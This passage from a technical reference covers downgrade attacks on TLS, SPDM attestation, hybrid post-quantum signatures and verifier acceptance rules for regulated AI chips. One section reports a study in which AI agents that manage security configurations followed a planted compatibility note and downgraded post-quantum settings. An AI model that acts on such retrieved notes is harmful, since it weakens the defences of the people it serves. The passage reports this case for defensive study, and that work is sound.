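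The formal definition of the defence has the same limit. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) considers an attacker who can read, drop, reorder or rewrite any message between two parties. The attacker wins if either party completes the exchange with a weaker set of algorithms than the strongest set both support. A protocol is downgrade-resilient if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. The definition assumes that both parties are honest and that the attacker can't break the algorithms themselves, so a proof of downgrade resilience wouldn't cover a forger of ECDSA signatures or a dishonest chip owner.

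### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad. Exported products used 512-bit RSA keys, 512-bit primes for Diffie-Hellman key exchange (a way for two parties to agree on a secret over a public channel), and 40-bit encryption keys. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers still had these options enabled fifteen years later.

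TLS did check the transcript, but in the versions then in use, the check was only as secure as the key exchange. At the end of the handshake, each side sent a keyed hash of the messages, using a key derived from the secret they had just agreed on. An attacker who could break the key exchange quickly enough could compute that key and forge both hashes.

The FREAK attack of 2015 used export-grade RSA. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), which describes the attack, tested how popular TLS software handled out-of-order or unexpected messages. In FREAK, the attacker changes a client's request for ordinary RSA into a request for the export version. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key. A correct client would reject the temporary key because it hadn't requested export RSA, but several widely used programs accepted it.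 Factoring such a key took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same temporary key until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and intercept connections for weeks. Scans at the time found export-grade RSA enabled on roughly a quarter of HTTPS servers, though the attack worked only if the client was also vulnerable.

Logjam, published a few months later, downgrades a connection to export-grade Diffie-Hellman without relying on that flaw (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*). The server signed its Diffie-Hellman values, but the signature didn't cover the name of the selected option, so the client accepted weak values with a valid signature as part of an ordinary exchange.

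Breaking Diffie-Hellman means computing a discrete logarithm, and most of that work depends only on the prime, which many servers can share. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that after a week of computation for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed only about a minute to break any exchange that used it. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same prime, so the researchers could compromise connections to 7% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites.

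DROWN exploited SSLv2, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s that experts had long considered obsolete. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, found 6 million of 36 million HTTPS servers still supporting it. The attack isn't strictly a downgrade, because the victim's client never uses SSLv2. Instead, the attacker uses the old protocol to decrypt a connection made with the new one:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections in which the client encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key.
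2. The attacker looks for one recorded secret whose encrypted form can be altered so that an SSLv2 server with the same RSA key will accept it.
3. The attacker sends the server further variations, making about 40,000 connections in all. With 40-bit export encryption, the attacker can work out from each reply whether the server accepted the variation and, if so, part of what it decrypted.
4. These answers narrow down the original secret until only one value remains.

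The calculations took under eight hours and cost $440 on Amazon's cloud. The attack decrypts about one in every 1,000 recorded connections, which is enough to steal a password. A faster version used a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and took under a minute on a single processor core.

Only 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable. The other vulnerable servers shared an RSA key with a different service, such as a mail server, that still supported the protocol. Disabling SSLv2 on one server wasn't enough if another service still supported it and used the same key. A chip designer can avoid a similar problem by deriving a separate key for each algorithm and each purpose.

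### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, includes several changes that address these attacks. It removed the export options and the method that FREAK and DROWN depended on, in which the client sends a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. For traditional Diffie-Hellman, it allows only a short list of standard groups, with primes of at least 2,048 bits.

It also made the server's signature cover the whole exchange up to that point, including the client's original list, so an attacker who breaks the key exchange can no longer hide a change to that list.

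An attacker might still try to make both sides use TLS 1.2. To prevent this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but uses an older version for a connection puts a fixed marker in the random number it sends. A client that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it sees the marker. In most TLS 1.2 key exchanges, the server signs that random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker without forging a signature. The old RSA key exchange has no such signature, which is one reason to disable TLS 1.2's weaker options as well.

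These changes worked because the server's signature was still secure in FREAK and Logjam. TLS 1.3 can't protect a client that still accepts a broken signature algorithm. Attestation is similarly vulnerable because its main output is a signature.

### How SPDM chooses an algorithm

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines three requests that a host sends to open an exchange with a component, such as an NVIDIA GPU. The host first asks which SPDM versions the component supports, then asks what the component can do, and finally sends a list of the algorithms the host supports. The component selects one algorithm of each type, and both sides use these until the component resets or the host starts the exchange again.

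The specification doesn't define how the chip should choose when it and the host share several algorithms, so a chip that always picks the weakest one complies. The host has more control, because the chip can select only from the host's list. If the host lists only ML-DSA-87, a chip that doesn't support it must reply that it has selected nothing. The host then gets no signed attestation, but it doesn't fall back to ECDSA by accident.

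The chip's signature on its measurements covers the opening messages as well as the measurement requests and replies. If an outsider changes any of these messages, the signature check will fail, as long as the selected signature algorithm is secure. SPDM also adds a label, such as "measurements signing" or "challenge_auth signing", to what the chip signs, so nobody can present a signature made for one purpose as if it were made for another.

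SPDM 1.4, published in May 2025, added ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM in all their standard sizes. It has no codes for LMS, XMSS or FN-DSA. Leaving out LMS and XMSS matters little, since a chip would struggle to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. The specification also has a field that lets other standards bodies supply codes for further algorithms, so adding a new scheme might not require a new version of SPDM.

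These additions create a new target for downgrade attacks. SPDM 1.3 has no codes of its own for post-quantum signatures, so an attacker who makes both sides use that version removes them all at once. DMTF recommends that the host choose the latest common version but doesn't require it. The signed transcript includes the list of versions, so the host can detect this tampering too, as long as the attacker can't forge the signature.

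According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), SPDM doesn't support hybrids, so a chip can't select both ECDSA and ML-DSA for the same exchange. A verifier that wants both signatures has to run SPDM twice with different algorithm lists and make sure both reports come from the same chip in the same state. It could connect the two runs by computing the second nonce from a fresh random number and the first report.

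Version 1.4 also organises certificates into "banks", one for each signature algorithm, each with up to eight certificate chains. DMTF's example device has banks for ECDSA, RSA and ML-DSA-87. This suits a gradual migration, because the manufacturer can add a new chain without disturbing the old ones. But each old bank remains available until someone removes it.

### Exchanges with no signature

The weakest setting in SPDM is no signature at all. A component can declare that it reports measurements but can't sign them, and the host must then request them unsigned. An outsider who inserts that declaration also removes the measurement signature that would have exposed the change. The host can still detect the change by sending a separate challenge, because the chip's signed reply covers the opening messages, which contain the declaration. A verifier should reject unsigned measurements in any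 case.

One passage in version 1.4.0 could have the same effect by accident. It requires the host to request unsigned measurements if the component has selected nothing in two fields, one for traditional signature algorithms and one for algorithms from other standards bodies, but it omits the new field for post-quantum algorithms. When a chip selects ML-DSA, the two older fields are empty, so software that followed the passage literally would stop requesting signed measurements once the chip migrated. This is presumably a drafting error, since DMTF includes measurements among the messages that ML-DSA can sign, but an inspector should confirm that a migrated chip still sends signed measurements.

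Instead of signatures, SPDM can use keys that the two sides already share, but this mode has had a more serious flaw. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, modeled SPDM 1.2 mathematically and used an automated prover to search for attacks. They found that someone on the network could completely defeat authentication in the shared-key mode by exploiting how it interacts with the protocol's other modes. The attack worked on SPDM's reference software, and DMTF registered it as a critical vulnerability. A regulator that keeps shared keys as a last resort therefore needs to test that mode as carefully as the one it uses every day.

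### Outsiders and dishonest owners

The formal definition of downgrade resilience assumes two honest parties, but the owner of a regulated chip controls one end of the protocol and may have a reason to cheat. On an NVIDIA GPU, a driver on the owner's machine queries the chip. The driver can send a list of algorithms that contains only ECDSA, so the owner doesn't need to intercept one.

| Attacker | Method | Result of signing the transcript |
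|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can't forge ECDSA | Deletes ML-DSA from the list | The verifier detects the change |
| Outsider who can forge ECDSA | Deletes ML-DSA, then replaces the chip's signature | The verifier sees a valid transcript |
| Owner who can't forge ECDSA | Sends the chip a list with only ECDSA | The transcript is accurate, and the verifier has to decide whether to accept ECDSA |
| Owner who can forge ECDSA | Recovers the chip's private key and writes the whole exchange in software | The transcript is false but has a valid signature |

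An owner who insists on ECDSA while it is still secure sends the regulator honest reports, because the measurements come from a genuine chip and nobody could have changed them. But the regulator may get used to accepting ECDSA reports. Once the owner can forge ECDSA signatures, the false reports will look exactly like the earlier honest ones.

Only the verifier can prevent this, by refusing ECDSA. It has to refuse ECDSA even from owners who have merely been slow to update, because it can't distinguish an old chip from a laptop with that chip's private key. If the verifier exempts any chip whose owner claims it is too old to switch, a forger will make the same claim.

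Refusing ECDSA doesn't stop an owner from disconnecting the chip or an outsider from blocking its messages. But the regulator then sees a missing report instead of a convincing false one, and can send an inspector.

### Attacks that avoid negotiation

An attacker can also return a chip to a weaker state by reusing something that was once valid, such as old firmware. Because the manufacturer signed that firmware, the boot ROM will still accept it unless a mechanism such as an anti-rollback counter blocks it. An owner who reinstalls firmware from before a migration to a new algorithm gets a chip that supports only the old one. The old firmware may also have a known flaw that lets the owner extract a key or falsify measurements.

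Signing the transcript doesn't help here, because the chip reports its state accurately. The verifier can reject the old firmware's measurements only if the chip still reports them correctly. If the flaw lets the owner alter how the chip takes measurements, the report could contain the latest firmware's digest instead.

An old certificate chain can have a similar effect. Suppose the example chip receives an ML-DSA certificate in 2032, but its original ECDSA certificate has no expiry date. Device certificates often have none, because the manufacturer expects them to last as long as the chip. If the verifier still trusts the old chain in 2036, an owner with a quantum computer can recover the matching private key and sign reports with it. Deleting the old certificate from the chip does little to prevent this, because certificates are public and the owner can keep a copy.

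The verifier also has to check the algorithm used to sign every certificate in a chain, including certificates issued many years ago, because a forger needs to break only one of them. A forger who has broken an old ECDSA root key can use it to certify a new ML-DSA key made on a laptop. The resulting attestation has a valid ML-DSA signature, and a verifier that checked only that signature would accept it as coming from a chip that had migrated.

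Some designs attach two separate signatures to the same message, one with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA. During a migration, the verifier may accept messages with only an ECDSA signature so that older chips can still attest. An attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can then alter a message from a newer chip, sign it with ECDSA and delete the ML-DSA signature. The result looks like a normal message from an older chip.

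Marking the message as requiring two signatures doesn't solve this, because a forger can remove the mark before signing the new version. A composite signature makes it harder to use one half alone, but it doesn't protect a verifier that also accepts ordinary ECDSA signatures. The verifier needs some other way to determine that the chip should provide both signatures, such as its own list of migrated chips.

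### Downgrades during the post-quantum migration

Wi-Fi networks have a similar problem when they adopt post-quantum encryption. *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) tested a design that adds ML-KEM to a method of encrypting open networks. The access point announces its support for ML-KEM in an unprotected message. If an attacker removes the announcement, the device and the genuine access point use traditional encryption instead. The attacker can then record their traffic and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. In the prototype's default configuration, neither side detects the change.

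The design includes three countermeasures, but the prototype leaves out two of them, which detect tampering only after the device and the access point have agreed on a key. The third relies on the device remembering that the network supported ML-KEM last time or knowing this in advance. A device connecting for the first time without that information can't tell an attacked network from an older one that doesn't support ML-KEM.

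A regulator can avoid this weakness if the manufacturer gives it a list of each chip's serial number and supported algorithms before the first attestation. If a chip then offers only ECDSA but the list shows that it supports other algorithms, the regulator can see the mismatch. The list must be protected from tampering, because an owner who could change it could make a new chip look like an old one that supports only ECDSA.

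An attacker may also be able to persuade someone to weaken the settings. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) studied this with AI agents that manage security configurations. The agent retrieved a document containing a planted compatibility note, which claimed that a post-quantum key exchange was causing connection failures with older clients and recommended a traditional setting until engineers fixed the problem. The note didn't mention security or ask the agent to ignore its instructions.

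With no defence, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the change in all 40 trials. The control was a document of the same length and style that recommended nothing. The attack also worked in two third-party agent frameworks, and in a smaller test on a real configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may respond differently, but the note would also sound reasonable to a human administrator.

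An AI regulator could receive similar requests. Owners will sometimes have genuine trouble with new attestation software, and the simplest remedy is to accept the old algorithm for a while. Attestation would then work again without errors, so people could forget that the exception still existed. Reinstating an algorithm should therefore require approval from someone other than the person, or agent, trying to fix the failure.

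*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), by contrast, describes a system for protecting small companies' cloud data that doesn't negotiate algorithms. It allows only ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment, AES-256 for encryption and one post-quantum signature scheme. An attacker can't force a weaker option because the system doesn't have one. But if one of those algorithms fails, the system has no replacement ready, and every client will need new software before it can communicate securely again.

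That would be a poor choice for a chip that has to last until 2038. A regulator can get much of the same protection by restricting the verifier instead. The chip can keep several algorithms in reserve while the verifier lists only one. An attacker who edits that list can remove that algorithm but can't make the verifier accept another.

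## Setting the verifier's acceptance rule

The verifier's acceptance rule defines which algorithms, or combinations of them, count as proof. If the rule lists only one algorithm, an attacker can't downgrade the verifier, but the verifier has no protection if that algorithm fails. If chips sign with several algorithms, the regulator can instead choose to accept any one signature, require all of them, or require two out of three.

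### Any, all or two of three

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of somebody learning to forge signatures during a chip's life is 10% for ECDSA, 5% for ML-DSA and 2% for SLH-DSA, and that these events are independent. The ECDSA figure is probably too low, given the forecasts for quantum computers.

If the verifier accepts either ECDSA or ML-DSA, an attacker needs to break only one of them. Both survive with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so forgery becomes possible with probability 14.5%. A verifier that accepted only ECDSA would be safer. If the verifier requires both signatures, the probability that forgery becomes possible falls to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

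Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker has to break at least two of the algorithms. The probabilities of breaking each pair are 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, which add up to 0.8%. That sum triple-counts the case where all three algorithms fail, and counting it only once gives 0.78%.

The table also shows how often each rule would reject honest chips, assuming that at any moment each algorithm fails to produce a valid signature on 1% of them and that these failures are again independent.

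| Acceptance rule | Chance that forgery becomes possible | Honest chips rejected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA or ML-DSA | 14.5% | 1 |
| ML-DSA alone | 5% | 100 |
| ECDSA and ML-DSA | 0.5% | 199 |
| Any two of the three | 0.78% | 3 |
| All three | 0.01% | 297 |

On these numbers, requiring valid signatures from any two of the three algorithms is nearly as secure as requiring both ECDSA and ML-DSA, and it rejects far fewer honest chips. But every chip then needs a third algorithm and a certified key for it. SLH-DSA signs slowly, so chips would normally use ECDSA and ML-DSA, and use SLH-DSA only when one of those failed.

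The regulator also has to tighten a two-of-three rule after one of the algorithms is publicly broken. Once ECDSA is broken, an attacker needs to break only one more algorithm, either ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, which has a probability of 6.9%. Requiring valid signatures from both remaining algorithms lowers that to 0.1%. Updating a verifier that already requires both ECDSA and ML-DSA is less urgent, because losing ECDSA leaves it as secure as one that relies on ML-DSA alone.

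Whichever combination of signatures the verifier requires, it must check that they all cover the same report. An owner who can forge ECDSA signatures could have a genuine chip sign an honest report with ML-DSA, then forge an ECDSA signature on a false report. A verifier that checked the signatures separately and read the measurements from the ECDSA report would accept the false report.

### When one failure breaks both algorithms

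Multiplying the algorithms' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail for unrelated reasons. ML-DSA and FN-DSA both use structured lattices, so one advance could break both. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.25%. If 2 of those 5 percentage points come from an advance that breaks both at once, and the remaining failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 2.1%, more than eight times as high. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) recommends that protocol designers pick fallback algorithms different enough that one advance can't defeat them all.

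ECDSA and ML-DSA rely on different mathematics, but they have much else in common on a chip. Caliptra, for example, derives both keys from one device secret. If there is a 1% chance that the owner opens the package and extracts that secret, the risk of forgery under the "both" rule rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and most of that risk comes from physical extraction.

Shared code can have the same effect. Each scheme needs a fresh secret value for every signature, k in ECDSA and y in ML-DSA. If a fault makes the chip use the same k for two different messages, anyone who has both signatures can solve for the private key. Reusing y in ML-DSA likewise exposes the private list s, because subtracting one signature from the other gives z₁ − z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)s, and everything else in that equation is public. Careful designs compute k and y from the private key and the message so that a poor random number generator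 can't cause reuse, but both schemes then depend on the code that computes these values.

If an attacker can forge firmware, no acceptance rule for attestations will help, because a chip running the forged firmware will produce every signature the verifier requires.

### Honest chips that fail the check

Each extra signature adds another way for attestation to fail. The ML-DSA circuit that Park and colleagues tested had a flaw affecting roughly one signature in 1,300. If a regulator challenged 10,000 chips with that flaw once a minute, and every affected signature failed verification, it would see about 11,000 failures a day. Repeating each failed challenge once with a new nonce would reduce that to about nine a day.

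Retrying doesn't help when the failures have a common cause. A faulty driver release could stop ML-DSA signing on every chip in a data centre, and a verifier that required ML-DSA would then reject all of them. Under a two-of-three rule, the chips could attest with ECDSA and SLH-DSA until the manufacturer fixed the driver.

Accepting ECDSA alone until the problem went away would raise the chance of forgery from 0.5% to 10%, and owners could cause such failures on purpose to get the exception. The regulator should decide in advance what happens after a failed retry, such as an inspection or a short, recorded period in which the chip counts as unverified.

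### How a composite signature works

A composite signature is two or more signatures by different algorithms bound together so that all must verify. The IETF's version combines ML-DSA with a traditional algorithm, and software handles the result as if it came from a single scheme. A chip using ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA on P-384 would sign a report as follows:

1. It hashes the report.
2. It builds a new message from a fixed prefix, a label naming this exact pair of algorithms, any extra context, and the digest of the report.
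3. It signs the new message with each private key. For ML-DSA, it also supplies the label as the scheme's own context value.
4. It joins the two signatures into one string.

The verifier rebuilds the signed message, checks both signatures against a public key made of two keys joined together, and returns a single yes or no.

The label guards against a stripping attack, where someone removes one signature and presents the other to a verifier that expects only one. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, by Bindel, Hale and colleagues, distinguishes two levels of protection. Under weak non-separability, the remaining signature may still verify but carries evidence that another is missing, while under strong non-separability it fails to verify. An earlier IETF draft, *Composite ML-DSA* (2024), claimed the weak form. An ordinary ML-DSA verifier would reject the ML-DSA half because its context value is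 different. The ECDSA half is still a valid signature, but on a message that begins with the composite prefix and doesn't look like a report.

None of this protects a verifier that also accepts ordinary ECDSA reports made with the same key. IETF's *PQ Composite Sigs* (2023) therefore forbids using a component key anywhere else. That revision also removed an ambiguity about whether the verifier has to check every component, which shows how easily a written rule can leave unclear whether both signatures are required. A Caliptra chip already uses its ECDSA and ML-DSA keys separately, so it should derive a new pair under a new label to make composites.

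Reusing keys also permits mix-and-match forgeries. If the same ML-DSA key appears in two composite keys with different ECDSA partners, an attacker may be able to join the ML-DSA half of a signature made with one composite key to the ECDSA half of a signature made with the other. Including a hash of the whole composite public key in the signed message would prevent this.

A database of reports should identify each report by its digest rather than its signature. The standard guarantees that nobody can forge a signature on a new message, but not that each message has only one valid signature. Anyone can turn an ECDSA signature (r, s) into another valid one, (r, n − s), without the private key, so a database that identified reports by their signatures could count the same report twice.

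The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the IETF's standards, approved composite ML-DSA for certificates on 22 April 2026. *Composite Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm (ML-DSA) for use in X.509* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2026) defines pairings of ML-DSA with ECDSA, Ed25519, Ed448 and two forms of RSA. According to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026), many participants wanted fewer combinations, but all of them stayed because each had supporters.

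Standards for other formats are at earlier stages. A companion document for signed files, *Composite ML-DSA for use in Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)*, was still under IESG review in mid-2026. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for two formats that attestation services often use to return results. The IETF published a standard for ML-DSA alone in those formats in May, Prorock and Steele's *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (2026).

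A regulator could therefore use composites first for certificates and signed files. Live attestations would still need two linked SPDM runs.

### The dispute over hybrids

A composite is one kind of hybrid, a scheme that combines algorithms so that it stays secure as long as at least one of them does. Supporters of hybrids point to how often new schemes have failed. Bindel and colleagues cite research finding that, by 2023, published attacks had broken 48% of the proposals in the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition and 36% of those NIST selected for the second round. These figures count only attacks that work against every implementation of a scheme.

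Some of the failures came late. Żarski and colleagues list SIKE, a key-establishment scheme, and Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, among those broken using ordinary computers. These rates don't apply directly to ML-DSA, which remains unbroken after much more scrutiny than most of the unsuccessful candidates received. But they suggest that surviving several years of review is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, as the attack on HAWK showed again in 2026.

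Reddy (2026), in *Use of Composite ML-DSA in TLS 1.3*, adds that attackers may exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it, and that organisations need further time to switch after disclosure. A hybrid already in use protects them during both periods. The cryptographers who reviewed the November lattice results also recommended hybrids built on different mathematics.

The NSA has set out the main objections in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). It has analysed the CNSA 2.0 algorithms itself, is confident in them, and doesn't require hybrids for security. Its other points are practical:

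- Designers have to add negotiation and error handling, and programmers have to change and test more code.
- Everyone who communicates has to support both algorithms and the same way of combining them.
- Users will have to migrate again when they drop the traditional algorithm.
- Security products fail more often through errors in implementation or configuration than through broken algorithms, so effort spent on a second algorithm can make a product less secure.

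The NSA tells operators of national security systems not to deploy hybrids unless it has made an exception. It expects to make one for IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted networks, because ML-KEM-1024 keys don't fit in the protocol's opening messages. A smaller traditional key exchange comes first and protects the ML-KEM-1024 exchange.

NIST's position is closer to neutral. Barker and colleagues call hybrids a potentially good strategy during an uncertain transition, but they warn about complexity and the cost of setting up a hybrid root key that will later be replaced. Keeping separate traditional and post-quantum roots would let an organisation stop issuing certificates under the traditional one. They also note that some protocols may avoid a second migration by keeping the hybrid after the traditional algorithm has failed, if the overhead is small.

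That cost is small for an AI chip. Caliptra already has both algorithms, so the only new logic is in the verifier, where the regulator can correct mistakes. The regulator can also keep requiring the ECDSA signature until the chip retires, which removes the second migration. A maker that sells to national security customers can let them check ML-DSA alone, while an AI regulator asks the same chip for both signatures. The NSA's point about implementation errors is also a reason to require both, since a separate second signature can protect against an error in one scheme's code.

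The evidence about lattices is disputed. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, challenges a defence of using ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve partner. The defence is that no known attack exploits the scheme's module structure to beat general lattice methods at the sizes in use, and that solving random cases of the underlying problem is provably at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a related one.

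The defender conceded that the proof is asymptotic, so it applies as sizes grow without limit and guarantees little about any particular key. The proof also helps only if the worst cases are hard, and the November results made that less certain for very large structured lattices. The point about known attacks at sizes used in practice still holds.

A hybrid of ECDSA and a lattice-based signature gives no protection if a quantum computer breaks ECDSA and the lattice algorithm fails afterwards. Only a hybrid of two post-quantum algorithms would help then, and Barker and colleagues report that some standards bodies are considering them. For a chip that has to last until 2038, this risk is a good reason to keep an SLH-DSA key in reserve as well.

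### The case for one fixed suite

Some engineers would avoid these choices. WireGuard, a widely used program for private network connections, has one fixed set of algorithms for each version of its protocol. The two sides don't negotiate which algorithms to use, so an attacker has no list of options to tamper with. If one of the algorithms fails, the developers have to publish a new version and every user has to install it.

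The history of downgrade attacks is the best argument for this approach. In RFC 7696, the IETF's guidelines on algorithm agility, Housley supports agility but accepts much of this argument. He observes that adding algorithms is easy but removing them is very hard, because somebody always still depends on the old one. Code for rarely used algorithms collects undiscovered bugs. Administrators also choose badly under pressure, as when many sites responded to the 2011 BEAST attack on TLS by switching from modern algorithms to clearly weaker ones.

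Housley replies that every algorithm weakens with age, so no fixed choice can last. The first Wi-Fi standard had only one encryption method, WEP, and its designers built many details of the protocol around it. When researchers broke WEP, replacing it took a very large effort, partly because of those details. Housley wants every protocol to at least identify its algorithm, even if only through a version number. Ideally, it would also have a second, independent suite already in place in case the main one fails. Barker and colleagues make a similar case and expect further migrations after the post-quantum one. Housley is one of those colleagues, so the two documents aren't independent endorsements.

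Agile protocols allow algorithms to be replaced, but the replacement can still take years. Housley reports that the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years from specification to widespread use, although the specifications and code were straightforward to write. Vendors waited for their next major release, firmware for consumer devices was hard to find or didn't exist, and infrastructure providers waited until every client was ready.

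WireGuard's approach suits AI chips even less well, because it works only if everyone can and will install the new version.

A regulator can reconcile these positions more easily than the web can, because it controls the verifier. It can publish numbered rules, each specifying exactly one combination and its effective date. The chip and verifier then have nothing to negotiate, as in WireGuard, and the chips already hold the replacement, as Housley wants. His warning about unused code still applies, so the regulator should have each chip sign a labelled test message with its spare algorithm, perhaps once a week.

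### When several accepted algorithms beat one

A simple model developed for this reference shows when accepting several algorithms is safer than having only one. Let h be the chance per year that somebody breaks a given algorithm, and T the number of years a chip runs. "Exposure" is the expected time during which an attacker could forge the chip's attestations.

With one fixed algorithm, a break in year t leaves the chip exposed for the remaining T − t years. A break is about equally likely in any year, so the average remaining time is T/2. The chance of a break during the chip's life is about hT, so the expected exposure is hT²/2.

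Suppose the verifier accepts any of k algorithms and removes each one d years after it breaks. About khT of them will break during the chip's life, and each break causes d years of exposure, so the total is about khTd years. This is less than hT²/2 when kd is less than T/2. That condition doesn't depend on h, as long as h is small and the same for every algorithm.

For the example chip, T is 8 years, so agility reduces exposure only if kd is below 4. With three algorithms, removal must therefore take less than 16 months. If h is 1%, the fixed algorithm has an exposure of 0.32 years. Using three algorithms lowers this to 0.24 years if removal takes one year (kd = 3), but raises it to 0.48 years if removal takes two (kd = 6).

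The formula slightly overstates the exposure from slow removal, because some chips retire before the d years are up. After correcting for this, accepting three algorithms would still be about two and a half times as bad as accepting one if removal took five years. Removing SHA-1 has taken much longer than five years.

The model also ignores that the risk to ECDSA rises over time and is much higher than the risk to SLH-DSA. In practice, the weakest algorithm on the list would therefore account for most of the exposure. The model also assumes that the regulator keeps trusting a fixed algorithm after a public break. A sensible regulator would stop trusting it, and would then have no attestation from chips that rely on it until they retired.

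### Breaks that stay secret

The removal time d is measured from when an attacker can first forge signatures, not from when the public finds out. If a government keeps its method secret for five years and the regulator takes another year to respond once it's public, d is six years. Attack methods have stayed secret for longer than that. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974, but academics didn't publish it until 1990.

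Keeping a break secret doesn't change the exposure from a fixed algorithm, which would stay in use even if the break were public. But secrecy can eliminate the whole advantage of agility. If no break ever became public, accepting any of three algorithms would give nearly three times the exposure of accepting one. The table shows the model's results for this section's rules, with h at 1% and T at 8 years.

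| Acceptance rule | Exposure if every break is public | Exposure if every break stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed algorithm, never replaced | 117 days | 117 days |
| Any of three, each removed one year after its break | 88 days | 350 days |
| One at a time, replaced one year after its break | 29 days | 117 days |
| Any two of three, never replaced | 19 days | 19 days |
| Two required together, never replaced | 6 days | 6 days |

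On these figures, accepting any of three algorithms would be worse than using one fixed algorithm if more than about one break in nine stayed secret. Accepting only one of the three at a time is never worse than using a fixed algorithm, because the spares add no exposure while the verifier rejects them.

Requiring both signatures works best because it protects the verifier before anyone knows that an algorithm has been broken. The chance that both algorithms have failed by year t is about (ht)², which adds up to h²T³/3, or 6 days, of expected exposure over the chip's life. This result depends heavily on the algorithms failing independently. An additional 0.1% annual risk of a single event defeating both would add 12 days, tripling the exposure.

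For the example chip, the regulator should therefore require both ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA on every live attestation and keep SLH-DSA in reserve. If ECDSA fails publicly, nothing has to change that day, but the verifier then depends on ML-DSA alone, so the regulator should start adding another algorithm to pair with it. If ML-DSA fails, the remaining protection is ECDSA, which a quantum computer could break, so a replacement is much more urgent.

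## Migrating chips already in use

Requiring ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA together is practical for the example chip because its designer can build in both. The NVIDIA GPUs already in data centres almost certainly sign with ECDSA alone. A regulator that wants a second signature from them first has to find out which ones can produce it. It then has to certify a new key for each of those GPUs while the old key can still identify the chip.

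### Finding out what each chip signs with

The inventory needs an entry for every signature a machine makes or checks, because one product may use a post-quantum algorithm for firmware and an elliptic curve for attestation. Each entry should state the algorithm, whether its code is in silicon or firmware, and whether the manufacturer still issues updates. The inventory should also cover host processors and network cards, because they sign their own reports and the GPU's driver runs on the host.

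In an August 2026 interview with Quantum Computing Report, Steve Orrin, Intel's chief technologist for US federal customers, said that ordinary scanning tools usually stop at the operating system and miss the code beneath it. He estimated that about 80% of that code is in ROMs and other components that run before the BIOS.

On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the security processor checks a 3,072-bit RSA signature on the control processor's first firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. These GPUs almost certainly use ECDSA for attestation, and a quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA.

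The kernel documentation doesn't name the algorithm for the earlier check, in which the boot ROM verifies the security processor's firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe secure boot but don't name its signature algorithms either. This is a serious gap because any update to the security processor's firmware would have to pass the ROM's check. If the RSA check is in that firmware, NVIDIA could replace it with such an update. Whether an update could add ML-DSA attestation depends on which internal processor signs the reports, and public accounts disagree about that.

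NVIDIA's newer network cards are further along in adopting post-quantum cryptography for firmware than for attestation. NVIDIA describes the ConnectX-9's secure boot process as a hybrid of post-quantum and traditional cryptography. But NVIDIA's datasheet for the card lists only SPDM 1.1 and 1.2 for attestation, and both versions predate SPDM's post-quantum signature codes. A card's product name isn't enough to identify its capabilities, because NVIDIA sells several versions of one ConnectX-9 model and marks only some part numbers "PQC Ready".

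AMD lists an integrated Caliptra and "LMS only" post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 server processors. LMS is suitable for checking firmware, but a chip can't safely sign reports with it, so attestation probably still uses ECDSA. Intel began building LMS and XMSS checks for low-level firmware into its processors five generations ago, according to Orrin, and its 2027 platform will complete a first set of post-quantum functions for users.

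Intel's attestation for protected virtual machines works differently from NVIDIA's. An isolated program called the Quoting Enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which a separate provisioning key certifies (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). Intel could probably add a new algorithm to the program through an update, but the old provisioning key would still certify the new attestation key.

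| Product | Firmware check | Attestation signature | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | RSA for the control processor; boot ROM algorithm unconfirmed | Almost certainly ECDSA on P-384 | Signing firmware and certificates; perhaps also a check fixed in ROM |
| NVIDIA GB200 switch trays | For NVIDIA to confirm | ECDSA on P-384 | Signing firmware, certificates and SPDM version |
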